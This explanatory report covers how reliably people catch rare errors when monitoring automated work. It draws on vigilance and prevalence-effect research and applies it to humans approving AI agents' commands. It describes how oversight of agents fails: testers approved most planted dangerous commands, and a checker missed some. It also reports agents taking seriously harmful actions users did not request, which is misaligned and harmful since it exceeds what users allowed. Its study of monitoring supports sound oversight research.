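# How often people catch rare errors when they monitor automated work

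## What does a human monitor do, and how is the catch rate measured?

People in many jobs check work that is nearly always correct. Radar operators and factory inspectors have done so for decades, and programmers now do it when they supervise AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by taking a series of actions on a computer. For example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a manual mode in which it asks the user for permission before it runs a command. Most of the commands are probably safe and routine, and users approve 97% of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers refused it.

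That result, 13.6%, is a catch rate, the share of the errors present that the human monitor detects. The miss rate is the remainder, here 86.4%. An escaped error is one that the monitor misses and that therefore takes effect. No errors escaped in this experiment because the experimenters changed only the text of the request and no dangerous command could run.

In manual mode, Claude Code waits for the user's approval. Human-on-the-loop supervision is looser, because the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), treats oversight during operation as the most consequential kind, since the person can still step in before an output takes effect. With or without a permission request, the person has to judge whether an action is wrong, but a person on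 the loop also has to notice that there is something to judge.

### Watching and inspecting

How hard it is to catch an error depends partly on how long the evidence remains available. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers watched their scopes for blips from German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay, and an observer who missed a blip might be unable to look at it again. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research on such tasks, notes that people miss brief signals more often than lasting ones. The benefit of a longer signal levels off at about four seconds.

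A factory inspector holding a finished part can look at it again. In *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, See, Drury and colleagues identify the two most complex steps of inspection as searching the item and then judging what the search finds. An inspector can therefore miss a scratch by never looking at it or by seeing it and judging it acceptable. Time affects both steps, with too little leading inspectors to miss defects and too much leading them to reject good parts.

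Agents fall somewhere between the radar scope and the factory part. The log of an agent's actions usually remains, so a person can check it afterwards, but by then a deleted file may be impossible to recover. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) calls checking during the run real-time monitoring and checking afterwards post-hoc auditing. In one of the paper's examples, Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A real-time monitor has to keep up with those messages as they appear, while an auditor can read them at any pace.

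### The four outcomes

Each item a monitor judges is either wrong or correct, and the monitor either flags it or lets it through. The four possible outcomes are a catch, a miss, a false alarm (correct work that the monitor flags) and a correct pass.

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 items, and 1% of them contain an error. This share is the prevalence. The monitor catches 70% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of the correct items.

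| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Item is wrong** | 7 catches | 3 misses | 10 |
| **Item is correct** | about 50 false alarms | about 940 correct passes | 990 |

The monitor catches seven of the ten errors and misses three. It raises about 57 flags in total, so about one flag in eight marks a real error. Most flags are false alarms, even though the false-alarm rate is low, because there are 99 correct items for every wrong one.

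The overall share of correct judgments is a nearly useless measure of this work. The monitor in the example judges about 95% of the items correctly, but a person who approved all 1,000 without reading them would judge 99% correctly and catch no errors.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A catch rate of 70% also needs to be reported with its false-alarm rate, because anyone can catch every error by flagging every item. Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, separates two things that affect the catch rate. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well an observer can tell errors from correct work, regardless of how willing they are to report errors. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence an observer requires before reporting an error. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same theory to people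 who oversee AI.

In the theory, every item gives the observer some evidence that something is wrong. Errors give more evidence on average, but some correct items look worse than some errors. The observer flags any item whose evidence exceeds the criterion. With a lower criterion, the observer catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. The observer can catch more errors with fewer false alarms only if errors become easier to tell apart from correct items.

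Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the same as the catch rate, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that the observer flags. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the observer cannot tell errors from correct work. A c of 0 means the observer leans neither toward nor against flagging items, and a positive c means the observer is reluctant to flag them.

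For the monitor in the example, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(5%) is −1.64, so d′ is about 2.17 and c is about 0.56. These values mean the monitor distinguishes errors from correct work fairly well but is somewhat reluctant to flag.

Suppose the catch rate falls from 70% to 44%. The monitor may have grown tired of false alarms and started flagging only the more glaring cases. That would fit a drop in the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, which leaves sensitivity (d′) at 2.17 and raises c to 1.24. If the false-alarm rate has instead stayed at 5%, d′ has dropped to about 1.5, and the monitor has become worse at telling errors from correct items. Both monitors miss the same number of errors, but they need different help. The first can get back to 70% by flagging more readily, which would return the false-alarm rate to 5%. The second would have to accept false alarms on about 17% of correct items to reach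 the same catch rate.

In 1949 the radiologist Garland pointed out that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which his profession found disturbing. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that the radiologists disagreed partly because they used different criteria.

The formulas have limits that matter for rare errors. They assume that the evidence from errors and the evidence from correct items follow normal curves of equal spread, which researchers cannot check from simple yes-or-no judgments. They also give no usable value when an observer raises no false alarms, because z(0) is minus infinity, so researchers substitute a small number, commonly half a false alarm. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, note that false alarms in studies of long watches are often close to zero from the start. More caution cannot lower them further, so a rising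 criterion looks the same as falling sensitivity. For the Claude Code experiment, Anthropic does not report how often testers refused safe commands, so readers cannot separate the 13.6% into sensitivity and criterion.

### Finding out what the monitor missed

These calculations assume that someone knows how many errors occurred. Catches are easy to count because the monitor reports them, but errors the monitor misses go unreported.

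Researchers can get round this by planting known errors in the work. These are called seeded errors, and they are used to measure or maintain the catch rate. Seeding can also provide enough errors for a precise measurement. If errors naturally occur in 1% of items, a thousand items contain about ten. If a monitor catches seven of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from 35% to 93%. Anthropic planted 1,053 commands, enough to measure the testers' catch rate to within about two percentage points.

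Seeding does not show whether the planted errors resemble real ones. Anthropic tested its automated checker, a classifier that can approve or block commands in place of the user, with the safety company Apollo Research. The checker missed 7% of a set of artificial attacks, and Anthropic says this figure should not be taken as its miss rate on real traffic. The human testers knew they were being evaluated and were not working on their own projects, so a bad command put nothing of theirs at risk. Planting many errors also makes errors more common than they are in normal work, and people tend to catch a larger share of common errors than of rare ones.

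Later follow-up avoids artificial errors. The researcher waits for consequences, such as a program that fails in use or a patient who turns out to have the disease that the radiologist did not report. Some errors never come to light, and leaving them out makes the monitor look better than they were. Follow-up can also make the monitor look worse, since a tumour may have been invisible when the radiologist read the image. The result also depends a good deal on which cases the researchers follow. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, but included only sessions that its safety system had already flagged. Of the manually approved sessions in that group, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. This figure is not a miss rate, and it excludes anything that went wrong in unflagged sessions.

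The remaining method is a second reading, in which another reader examines the same case. It is blinded if that reader cannot see the first verdict. Any error that only the second reader finds counts as a miss by the first. The method's weakness is dependence, the tendency of two checkers to miss the same errors, because errors that both miss go uncounted. Dependence also means that a second check catches fewer errors than it would if the checkers' misses were unrelated.

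The Claude Code experiment shows how far dependence can mislead, because the true number of errors is known. Anthropic ran its automated checker on the same 1,053 commands, and it blocked 937 of them, including 137 of the 143 that the testers refused. A researcher who had only the two sets of verdicts, and who used the human catches as the standard, would estimate the checker's catch rate at 137 out of 143, or 96%. Its real catch rate was 89%. The testers and the checker let the same 110 dangerous commands through, and comparing their verdicts would not have revealed any of them.

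Each method also requires deciding beforehand what counts as an error. Passi and Singh describe a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent's averages fell within the permitted tolerance, so a check of the output would have passed them. But when the researchers checked its procedure, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to be close to the average. A monitor who approved the result missed an error only if a faulty method counts as an error even when the averages are within tolerance.

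### Figures that are not catch rates

Organisations usually have easier access to other figures, such as the approval rate. If users approve 97% of 1,000 requests, they refuse 30. If ten of the 1,000 requests are dangerous commands, the refusals could include all ten or none, so the approval rate is consistent with any catch rate from 0 to 100%. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may well be true, but careful users of a reliable agent would also approve nearly everything, and the planted commands were what settled the question.

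A count of errors found also doesn't show how many were missed. A monitor who finds seven errors could have caught all of them or only a tenth, and a falling count may mean better work or worse checking. Anthropic reports that the automated checker blocks something in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, and calls this evidence that the checker is "doing real work". The figure doesn't show how many of the blocked commands were dangerous, or how many dangerous ones went through.

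A monitor's confidence also can't be used as a measure of the catch rate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes delivered a defect that passed the available checks. They often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026), a new display of an agent's work raised reviewers' confidence but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

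### Three effects that lower the catch rate

Three effects can lower the catch rate of someone who monitors a reliable system, and people often confuse them. The vigilance decrement is a decline in detection performance the longer someone monitors. The psychologist Norman Mackworth first measured it in the 1940s, prompted by radar observers' lapses. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, largely because rarity raises the observer's criterion, the amount of evidence they need before reporting an error. This effect can occur from the start of a session. Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system that has been reliable, so a complacent monitor does not look for evidence of errors. The related automation bias is following an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong, even if that evidence is on the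 screen.

In ordinary supervision, the three effects tend to occur together. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The later group had worked longer, had met only one dangerous command in more than 50 requests, and had watched the agent behave well all that time. Any of the three effects could have caused the drop. To separate them, an experimenter has to change one condition and hold the others constant, for example by giving fresh observers rare errors to find with no machine involved.

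## Does detection fall the longer people watch?

Laboratory researchers have isolated the effect of time spent watching by having people monitor a simple display without automated help and comparing their catch rates early and late in the session. The catch rate usually falls, mostly within the first half hour. In the few studies of people doing their real jobs, the drop is often small or absent.

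### Mackworth's Clock Test

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar observers were missing submarines. For his Clock Test, published in 1948, he reduced their job to watching a six-inch pointer that moved like a clock hand over a plain white surface. The pointer moved in equal steps, one every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and the observer had to report the double jump. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or about one movement in a hundred.

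The observers' accuracy fell by about 10% after 30 minutes and then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour watch, according to the National Academies' review. Other early laboratories recorded similar or larger falls. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces curves from three laboratories, all with about 30 signals an hour. The catch rate fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory and from around 70% to slightly above 50% in the other two.

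Mackworth also tried interrupting the watch. Observers who rested for half an hour after their first half hour recovered fully. Others did a two-hour watch while waiting for a telephone message. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detections rose sharply when the message came after an hour and urged them to try harder, so they could evidently still see the double jumps. Mackworth told some observers to be on high alert when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but this advance warning did not change their performance.

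Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined the results of 37 studies to estimate the usual size of the decline. For stationary signals, such as a spot of light, the decline was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. It was larger for moving signals, such as the pointer in Mackworth's Clock Test, and Teichner attributed the difference to tired eyes. If he was right, the Clock Test overstates how much attention declines. He also thought the data were poor, because few experimenters had properly measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began, and many averaged detections over periods of 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the part of the watch when performance changes fastest.

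More recent tasks can produce a decline within minutes, even in jumping spiders. In a 2019 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, the spiders' detections fell from about 57% to 40% over roughly 12 minutes, and people's fell from about 80% to 70%.

### Do people see less or report less?

A falling catch rate can come from lower sensitivity or from a higher criterion. Two pairs of researchers tried to separate these causes in 1963. Broadbent and Gregory found that the criterion rose, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell.

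In 1979 Raja Parasuraman showed that whether detection falls over time depends on the task. His participants listened to sounds for 45 minutes, at either 15 or 30 a minute. Some heard bursts of noise and had to detect a tone inside a burst, so they could judge each burst by itself. The others heard tones and had to detect slightly louder ones, so they had to compare each tone with their memory of the usual loudness. All the participants rated their confidence after every sound, which gave Parasuraman a better estimate of sensitivity than yes-or-no answers would have.

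| | 15 sounds a minute | 30 sounds a minute |
|---|---|---|
| **Tone inside noise (no comparison with memory)** | Criterion rises | Criterion rises |
| **Louder tone (comparison with memory)** | Criterion rises | Criterion rises and sensitivity falls |

Catches and false alarms both fell in all four conditions, which suggests a rising criterion. Sensitivity fell only when the sounds came quickly and the listener had to remember the standard. In a second experiment, with flashing lights, it again fell only in the task that relied on memory. Earlier studies fitted this pattern, with the line between slow and fast at about one event every 2.5 seconds. Where sensitivity did fall, the loss was moderate, at around 20% according to a 1977 review by Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory.

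A 1995 meta-analysis by See, Howe, Warm and Dember suggested that sensitivity falls much more often than this. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, and sensitivity fell during the watch in the great majority of them.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many such falls are artefacts of having too few false alarms. Suppose an observer has a true sensitivity (d′) of 4 and sees 190 correct items in each ten-minute period. At first they catch 85% of the signals, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.15%. Later they become more cautious, and these rates drop to 70% and about 0.03%, but their sensitivity stays the same. They will probably raise no false alarms in either period. A researcher who substitutes the usual half a false alarm for each zero will calculate a d′ of 3.8 at first and 3.3 later, and will wrongly conclude that sensitivity has fallen.

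To show this, Thomson and his co-authors asked people to spot the names of four-legged animals among the names of everyday objects. For one group, they replaced some of the objects with animals that do not have four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. When they calculated sensitivity from all the words, it appeared to fall over time. When they used only the animal names, sensitivity held steady and the criterion rose.

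Fraulini and colleagues replied in 2017 that this argument does not account for large parts of the literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree. Parasuraman's result is harder to dismiss because he had confidence ratings for every sound and found no loss of sensitivity in three of his four conditions. Still, the criticism seems to hold for some later work. In one large dataset from 2021, sensitivity fell only among participants whose false-alarm rate was already close to zero.

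Part of the decline may come from lapses of attention rather than changes in sensitivity or criterion. An observer who looks away or daydreams for a few seconds reports nothing in that time, whether or not there is a signal. McCarley and Yamani (2021) varied the strength of the signals to estimate these lapses separately. They found that sensitivity fell, the criterion rose and lapses increased over the watch. Other researchers then applied their method to the 2021 dataset and found evidence for lapses instead of falling sensitivity.

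Skinner and Giesbrecht propose a task that might give clearer answers. People watch a stream of images, most lasting 800 milliseconds, and respond only to the roughly one in ten that lasts 1,120 milliseconds. Their catch rate declines within three minutes, so an experimenter can repeat the measurement many times in one session. People raise few false alarms on this task too. Skinner and Giesbrecht suggest encouraging more with instructions or rewards, which no one had reported trying with this task when they wrote. For now, a rising criterion is the best-established part of the vigilance decrement, and a loss of sensitivity is most credible for fast tasks that rely on memory.

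### Why does performance decline?

Psychologists have proposed many causes for the decline in detection, but Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues conclude in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that the field still has no unified theory.

One explanation is that people start out expecting too many signals. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, describes how trainees usually practise with many signals in a short time, to learn what the signals look like. They then expect signals to be common in the real task, and report fewer as they discover that signals are rare. In 1978 Craig analysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this idea. Participants tended to report too many signals at first, and their reports then fell towards the true number. Training people with fewer signals also reduces the decline. The effect may reinforce itself, because an observer who reports fewer signals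 may conclude that signals are even rarer and become more cautious about reporting them.

Wrong expectations could explain a rising criterion, but not the fall in sensitivity in Parasuraman's fast memory task. It is also unclear why half an hour's rest would restore observers' performance if they had simply learned how rare the signals were.

Other psychologists think that attention itself fails, but they disagree about whether monitoring demands too much of people or too little. According to the depletion account, watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental capacity. This fits the finding that performance declines more when events come faster. It also fits experiments in which observers did worse when events came at irregular intervals and they could not rest between them.

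According to the underload account, detection falls because monotony lowers people's arousal or lets their minds wander. Gawron cites studies in which poor detection accompanied low physiological arousal, and others in which caffeine, nicotine or loud noise reduced the decline. People also did better when threatened with an electric shock. Results for more complicated displays are mixed. In several experiments with 6 to 36 sources to monitor, detection fell little or not at all over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. But when Jerison had observers monitor three displays at once, their performance began to decline almost immediately.

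Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested the mind-wandering idea in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*. They had 64 students act as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. A picture of a part appeared every three seconds and stayed on the screen for a fifth of a second, and 5% of the parts were defective. Half of the students pressed a key to reject each defective part. The others pressed it to accept each good part and held back when they saw a defective one. Earlier researchers had designed this second procedure to make people respond mindlessly.

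Detection fell in both groups, and the students became more worried about how well they were doing. Both groups rated their mental workload near the top of the scale, far higher than people who had sorted playing cards did. If the students had stopped trying, they should have found the work easy, especially those in the second group.

These results count against the idea that monitors are simply idling. They are weaker evidence that the students ran out of attention, because the students rated their workload only once, at the end. The students also reported feeling less engaged than the card sorters did, as one would expect if their attention was drifting. Repeatedly returning one's attention to a dull task may be tiring. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation fits all the findings, and the varied effects of complexity, rest and event rate suggest they are right.

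### Breast screening in England and Norway

Laboratory participants know that no one will be hurt if they miss a signal. Even so, safety rules, such as those that give airport baggage screeners a break every 20 to 30 minutes, rest largely on laboratory results. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies on the vigilance decrement in a medical database but found only four done in real work.

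Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then added by far the largest study, which covers 1,069,566 women who attended breast screening in England and the 360 specialists who read their mammograms. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of the women (0.82%), and doctors diagnosed another 2,046 after symptoms appeared within the next three years. The screening software recorded the time of every decision, so the researchers could work out how many cases a reader had examined since their last break, defined as at least 20 minutes without a decision. Two readers examined each woman's images, but the researchers analysed only the first reader's decisions because the other reader's opinion could not have influenced them.

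Cancer detection did not fall significantly over as many as 200 consecutive cases, which would take most readers more than two hours. Meanwhile, readers became faster and recalled fewer women for further tests:

| Cases since last break | Women recalled | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th case | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th case | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

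Most recalled women turn out not to have cancer, and the drop in the recall rate is mostly a drop in false alarms. In a programme that screens two million women a year, 28,400 more women would be recalled at the highest recall rate than at the lowest.

The researchers checked whether the later cases were easier. In half of the data, the two readers had received the same batch in opposite orders, and recall rates and reading times fell in either order. They also fell when the researchers compared only sessions of similar minimum length, so the pattern did not come from quick, confident readers choosing longer sessions. Readers recalled more women again after a break, and they recalled the most at the start of a working day.

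Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe this as an improvement in accuracy, but their signal detection analysis suggests that readers became more cautious about recalling women, with no clear change in sensitivity. They propose that readers gradually spend less time searching and require more evidence, much as the multiple-decision model of visual search predicts for rare targets.

Greater caution should normally mean that readers catch fewer cancers. On the formulas given earlier, a reader who catches 80% of cancers and cuts their false-alarm rate from 4% to 2.5% through caution alone would then catch about 74%. The researchers suggest that the loss may have been smaller here because English readers recall women on such slight evidence that the extra recalls contain few cancers. But their data rule out only a steep decline in detection, not one as modest as the fall from 80% to 74%. They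 estimate that every five further cases multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, this compounds to a fall of about 8%, with an interval from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 3%.

An earlier Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, who read the mammograms of 610,104 women, found a modest decline. Over the first 100 cases of a session, the radiologists found 0.2 fewer cancers per thousand women, a relative fall of 5%. They also gave 10 fewer false alarms per thousand, a fall of 19%. The Norwegian researchers did not count missed cancers, so they could not calculate a catch rate. They also could not rule out that radiologists had put difficult cases aside for later or that higher-risk women came earlier in the batches. The 5% fall lies comfortably within the English study's confidence interval for 100 cases, although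 Taylor-Phillips and colleagues present the two studies as partly in conflict over cancer detection. In both studies, readers clearly became faster and less likely to recall women.

The English data came from a randomised trial called CO-OPS, whose organisers had expected a vigilance decrement. They reasoned that if both readers worked through a batch in the same order, both would be least alert for the same women, so in half of the batches the second reader started from the other end. Changing the order did not affect how many cancers the readers found. The typical batch contained only 35 women, so the trial mainly tested short sessions. However, reading 35 cases takes roughly 20 to 40 minutes, and in the laboratory most of the decline would already have occurred by then.

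### Radar operators and baggage screeners

The evidence from other jobs is much thinner. A 1944 Royal Air Force report recorded a decline in detection among radar operators after 30 minutes of searching for submarines and after 45 minutes of searching for aircraft. The report is brief and does not give the number of operators. In a later study, researchers mixed simulated signals into live air traffic data and saw no decline among 16 radar operators.

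At an international airport, researchers compared X-ray screeners who worked for their usual 20 minutes with others who could continue for up to 60 minutes and take a break when they chose. The two groups detected the same share of the simulated weapons and explosives added to the images. The screeners also felt more engaged when they could decide when to stop. Only 22 people took part, too few to rule out a moderate difference between the groups. Performance did decline over time when bags came at a high rate.

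### Why real work can differ from the laboratory

Expertise is one possible reason. Readers in the English programme must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, whereas laboratory participants usually get a few minutes of practice. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, people who had practised a task over several hundred trials until it became automatic showed no decline. Experienced readers also know how rare cancer is, so they have no mistaken expectations to correct. Yet their criterion still rises during each session and drops back after a break, which suggests that more than a learned expectation is involved.

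Real stakes probably matter as well, but expertise and motivation are evidently not enough to prevent a decline. The wartime radar observers were well trained and highly motivated, with lives depending on them, yet they still missed more submarines as the watch went on.

The radar observers had no control over their display, so a brief lapse was enough to miss a submarine. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has decided, so a reader whose mind has wandered can look again. Readers can also slow down or stop when they feel tired. In 1971, Broadbent concluded from laboratory work that detection does not decline when signals remain visible. The baggage study also fits this explanation, because detection declined only when the screeners were under pressure to keep up. Self-pacing and lasting images are the most likely reasons for the difference, although no one has varied them separately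 in real work.

Someone who approves an AI agent's actions one by one has advantages similar to the mammogram reader's. Each request stays on the screen until they answer it, so they can take a break without missing a request. But they may have far less training in spotting dangerous actions, and they rarely learn later which ones they missed.

A person on the loop is closer to the radar observer, because the agents set the pace and the chance to stop a harmful action may last only seconds. Supervising several agents at once makes events come faster, and the supervisor also has to remember what each agent is allowed to do. This work resembles the fast memory task in which Parasuraman found a loss of sensitivity. However, his participants judged the loudness of tones, and in the 1995 meta-analysis speed appeared to have less effect on memory tasks that use letters or numbers. His result may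 therefore not carry over directly to reading an agent's log.

In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in long sessions, even though every request waited for their answer. Judging by the comparisons above, time on watch alone would probably cause only a modest decline when requests wait, so the rarity of dangerous commands or growing trust in the agent may have contributed more.

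## Why are rare errors missed even by a fresh observer?

Rarity can lower the catch rate even when observers aren't tired. In the best-known demonstration, *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects that resembled baggage X-rays. Each picture stayed on the screen until the volunteer answered. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

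Researchers have since found this prevalence effect in many other searches. In an experiment described in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half of the bags contained one, and about 40% of the same weapons when only 2% of the bags did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) lists other examples, from finding a horizontal line among vertical ones to noticing hazards on the road.

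*Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) provides evidence that people don't miss rare targets just because they are tired from viewing the many pictures such experiments need. Wolfe and Van Wert gradually lowered the prevalence of targets from 100% to zero over 500 pictures, then raised it again over the next 500. The miss rate rose as targets became rarer and fell as they became common again, even though the observers had been working for longer by then. Changes in the miss rate lagged somewhat behind changes in prevalence, as one would expect if people judge how common targets are from the pictures they have seen recently.

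*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between a prevalence of 1–30% and one of 40–60%. When targets were rare, observers needed more evidence before reporting one. Their criterion was higher by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large difference. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, and the confidence interval included zero. The direction of the shift in criterion is hardly in doubt, but the figure of 1.8 may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

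Few of these experiments tested targets that appeared less than 1% of the time, and some real targets are much rarer. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2013) analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players inspect luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 forbidden items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found them only 27% of the time. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, because they were different objects from the common ones. Still, the result suggests that people respond to how rare each kind of target is, as well as to how rare targets are overall. Cancer is present in about 0.5% of screening mammograms, but architectural distortion, one of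 its signs, appears in fewer than 0.05%. Someone who supervises an AI agent might likewise be used to catching one common mistake and still overlook a kind of damage they have never seen.

### Does the effect hold for experts?

For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 test mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case went to only one radiologist, and none of the radiologists reported recognising a test case as out of place. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them each read all 100 cases in a single sitting of about three hours, knowing it was an experiment.

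The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader, so all 15 were visible.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that motivation cannot explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. But false alarms do more harm in the clinic. No healthy woman would be called back because of an answer in the laboratory, so the readers could flag cases more freely there, whatever the prevalence. Isolating the effect of prevalence is nearly impossible, because it would require either thousands of normal mammograms in the laboratory or a screening clinic in which half of the patients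 had cancer.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) made a similar comparison in Sweden with mammograms from 758 women, half of whom received a cancer diagnosis within two years. It compared the original screening decisions, taken from hospital records, with those of three other radiologists who read the same mammograms without being told how many cancers the set contained. In both rounds, two radiologists read each case and discussed any that either had flagged to reach a decision. The table gives the results of both studies, with d′ and c calculated from the earlier formulas.

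| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evans and colleagues: clinic** | 70% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| **Evans and colleagues: laboratory, 50% cancers** | 88% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| **Al-Bazzaz and colleagues: original screening** | 61% | 2% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| **Al-Bazzaz and colleagues: new reading, 50% cancers** | 81% | 33% | 1.3 | −0.2 |

The criterion was lower in both sets with many cancers, as the prevalence effect predicts. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think their radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was and began to flag more readily without meaning to. But sensitivity also changed, in opposite directions in the two studies. The difference in the American study could easily be chance, since the clinic figures rest on one reading of each case. The Swedish drop is too large to be explained by chance. The new readers had no earlier mammograms or patient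 histories to consult, which probably made the cancers harder to tell from harmless features. The missing information may also have made them flag more, so the Swedish study does not isolate prevalence either.

Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, suggests that low prevalence might account for half of the cancers that screening misses. This estimate is probably too high because it attributes the whole gap between clinic and laboratory to prevalence. There is better evidence that low prevalence makes experts miss more. Wolfe cites similar results from specialists reading cervical smears and from newly trained airport screeners, and Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices.

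In a second session six weeks later, the Swedish radiologists read the mammograms with an AI system whose threshold matched that of radiologists in ordinary screening. Their catch rate fell to 75% and their false-alarm rate to 14%, part of the way back to the original readers' rates. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also warn that if hospitals use AI to sort mammograms by risk, the radiologists who read the low-risk pile would see very few cancers and might miss more of them. The same concern applies to any automated filter that removes most errors before a person checks the rest.

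### Stopping sooner and demanding more evidence

Wolfe and Van Wert explain the prevalence effect with a multiple-decision model. An observer applies the criterion to one object in the picture at a time, until they find a target or reach a quitting threshold and answer that there is none. When targets are rare, observers raise the criterion and quit sooner. In the experiment with rising and falling prevalence, the time observers took to answer "no target" rose and fell with it, but the time they took to report a target did not.

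Quitting early should leave more targets unseen, and a higher criterion should lead observers to dismiss more of the targets they do see (Peltier and Becker, 2016). A programmer might likewise approve an agent's command without reading it, or read it and decide it is probably harmless.

People may miss rare errors partly because they stop searching too soon. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019), a review of research on baggage screening, reports that people look at fewer objects per image as targets become rarer. But people also miss rare targets when they have little opportunity to quit early. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) gave observers only a brief glimpse of a changing road scene, and the observers still often missed rare hazards.

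The meta-analysis shows no fall in measured sensitivity, even though observers who quit early get no evidence from the objects they never look at. This may be because they also find fewer harmless objects to mistake for targets. Continuous watching may be different. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025) had people monitor a stream of images. Sensitivity was lower when targets were less common, even though prevalence ranged only from 10% to 20%.

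### Are the misses only slips?

Someone who has answered "no" fifty times in a row may answer "no" again just before noticing the target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that such slips caused most of the prevalence effect. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, they had 20 young adults search for a tool among pictures of toys, clothing, birds and food. Each display disappeared as soon as the observer answered, but half of the observers could press a key during the next display to reverse their last answer.

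| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed, no correction possible | Tools missed, correction possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before their corrections, the second group had missed nearly as many tools as the first. Observers who could not correct themselves also slowed down after a miss, although nobody had told them they had missed anything, so they had evidently noticed some of the tools too late.

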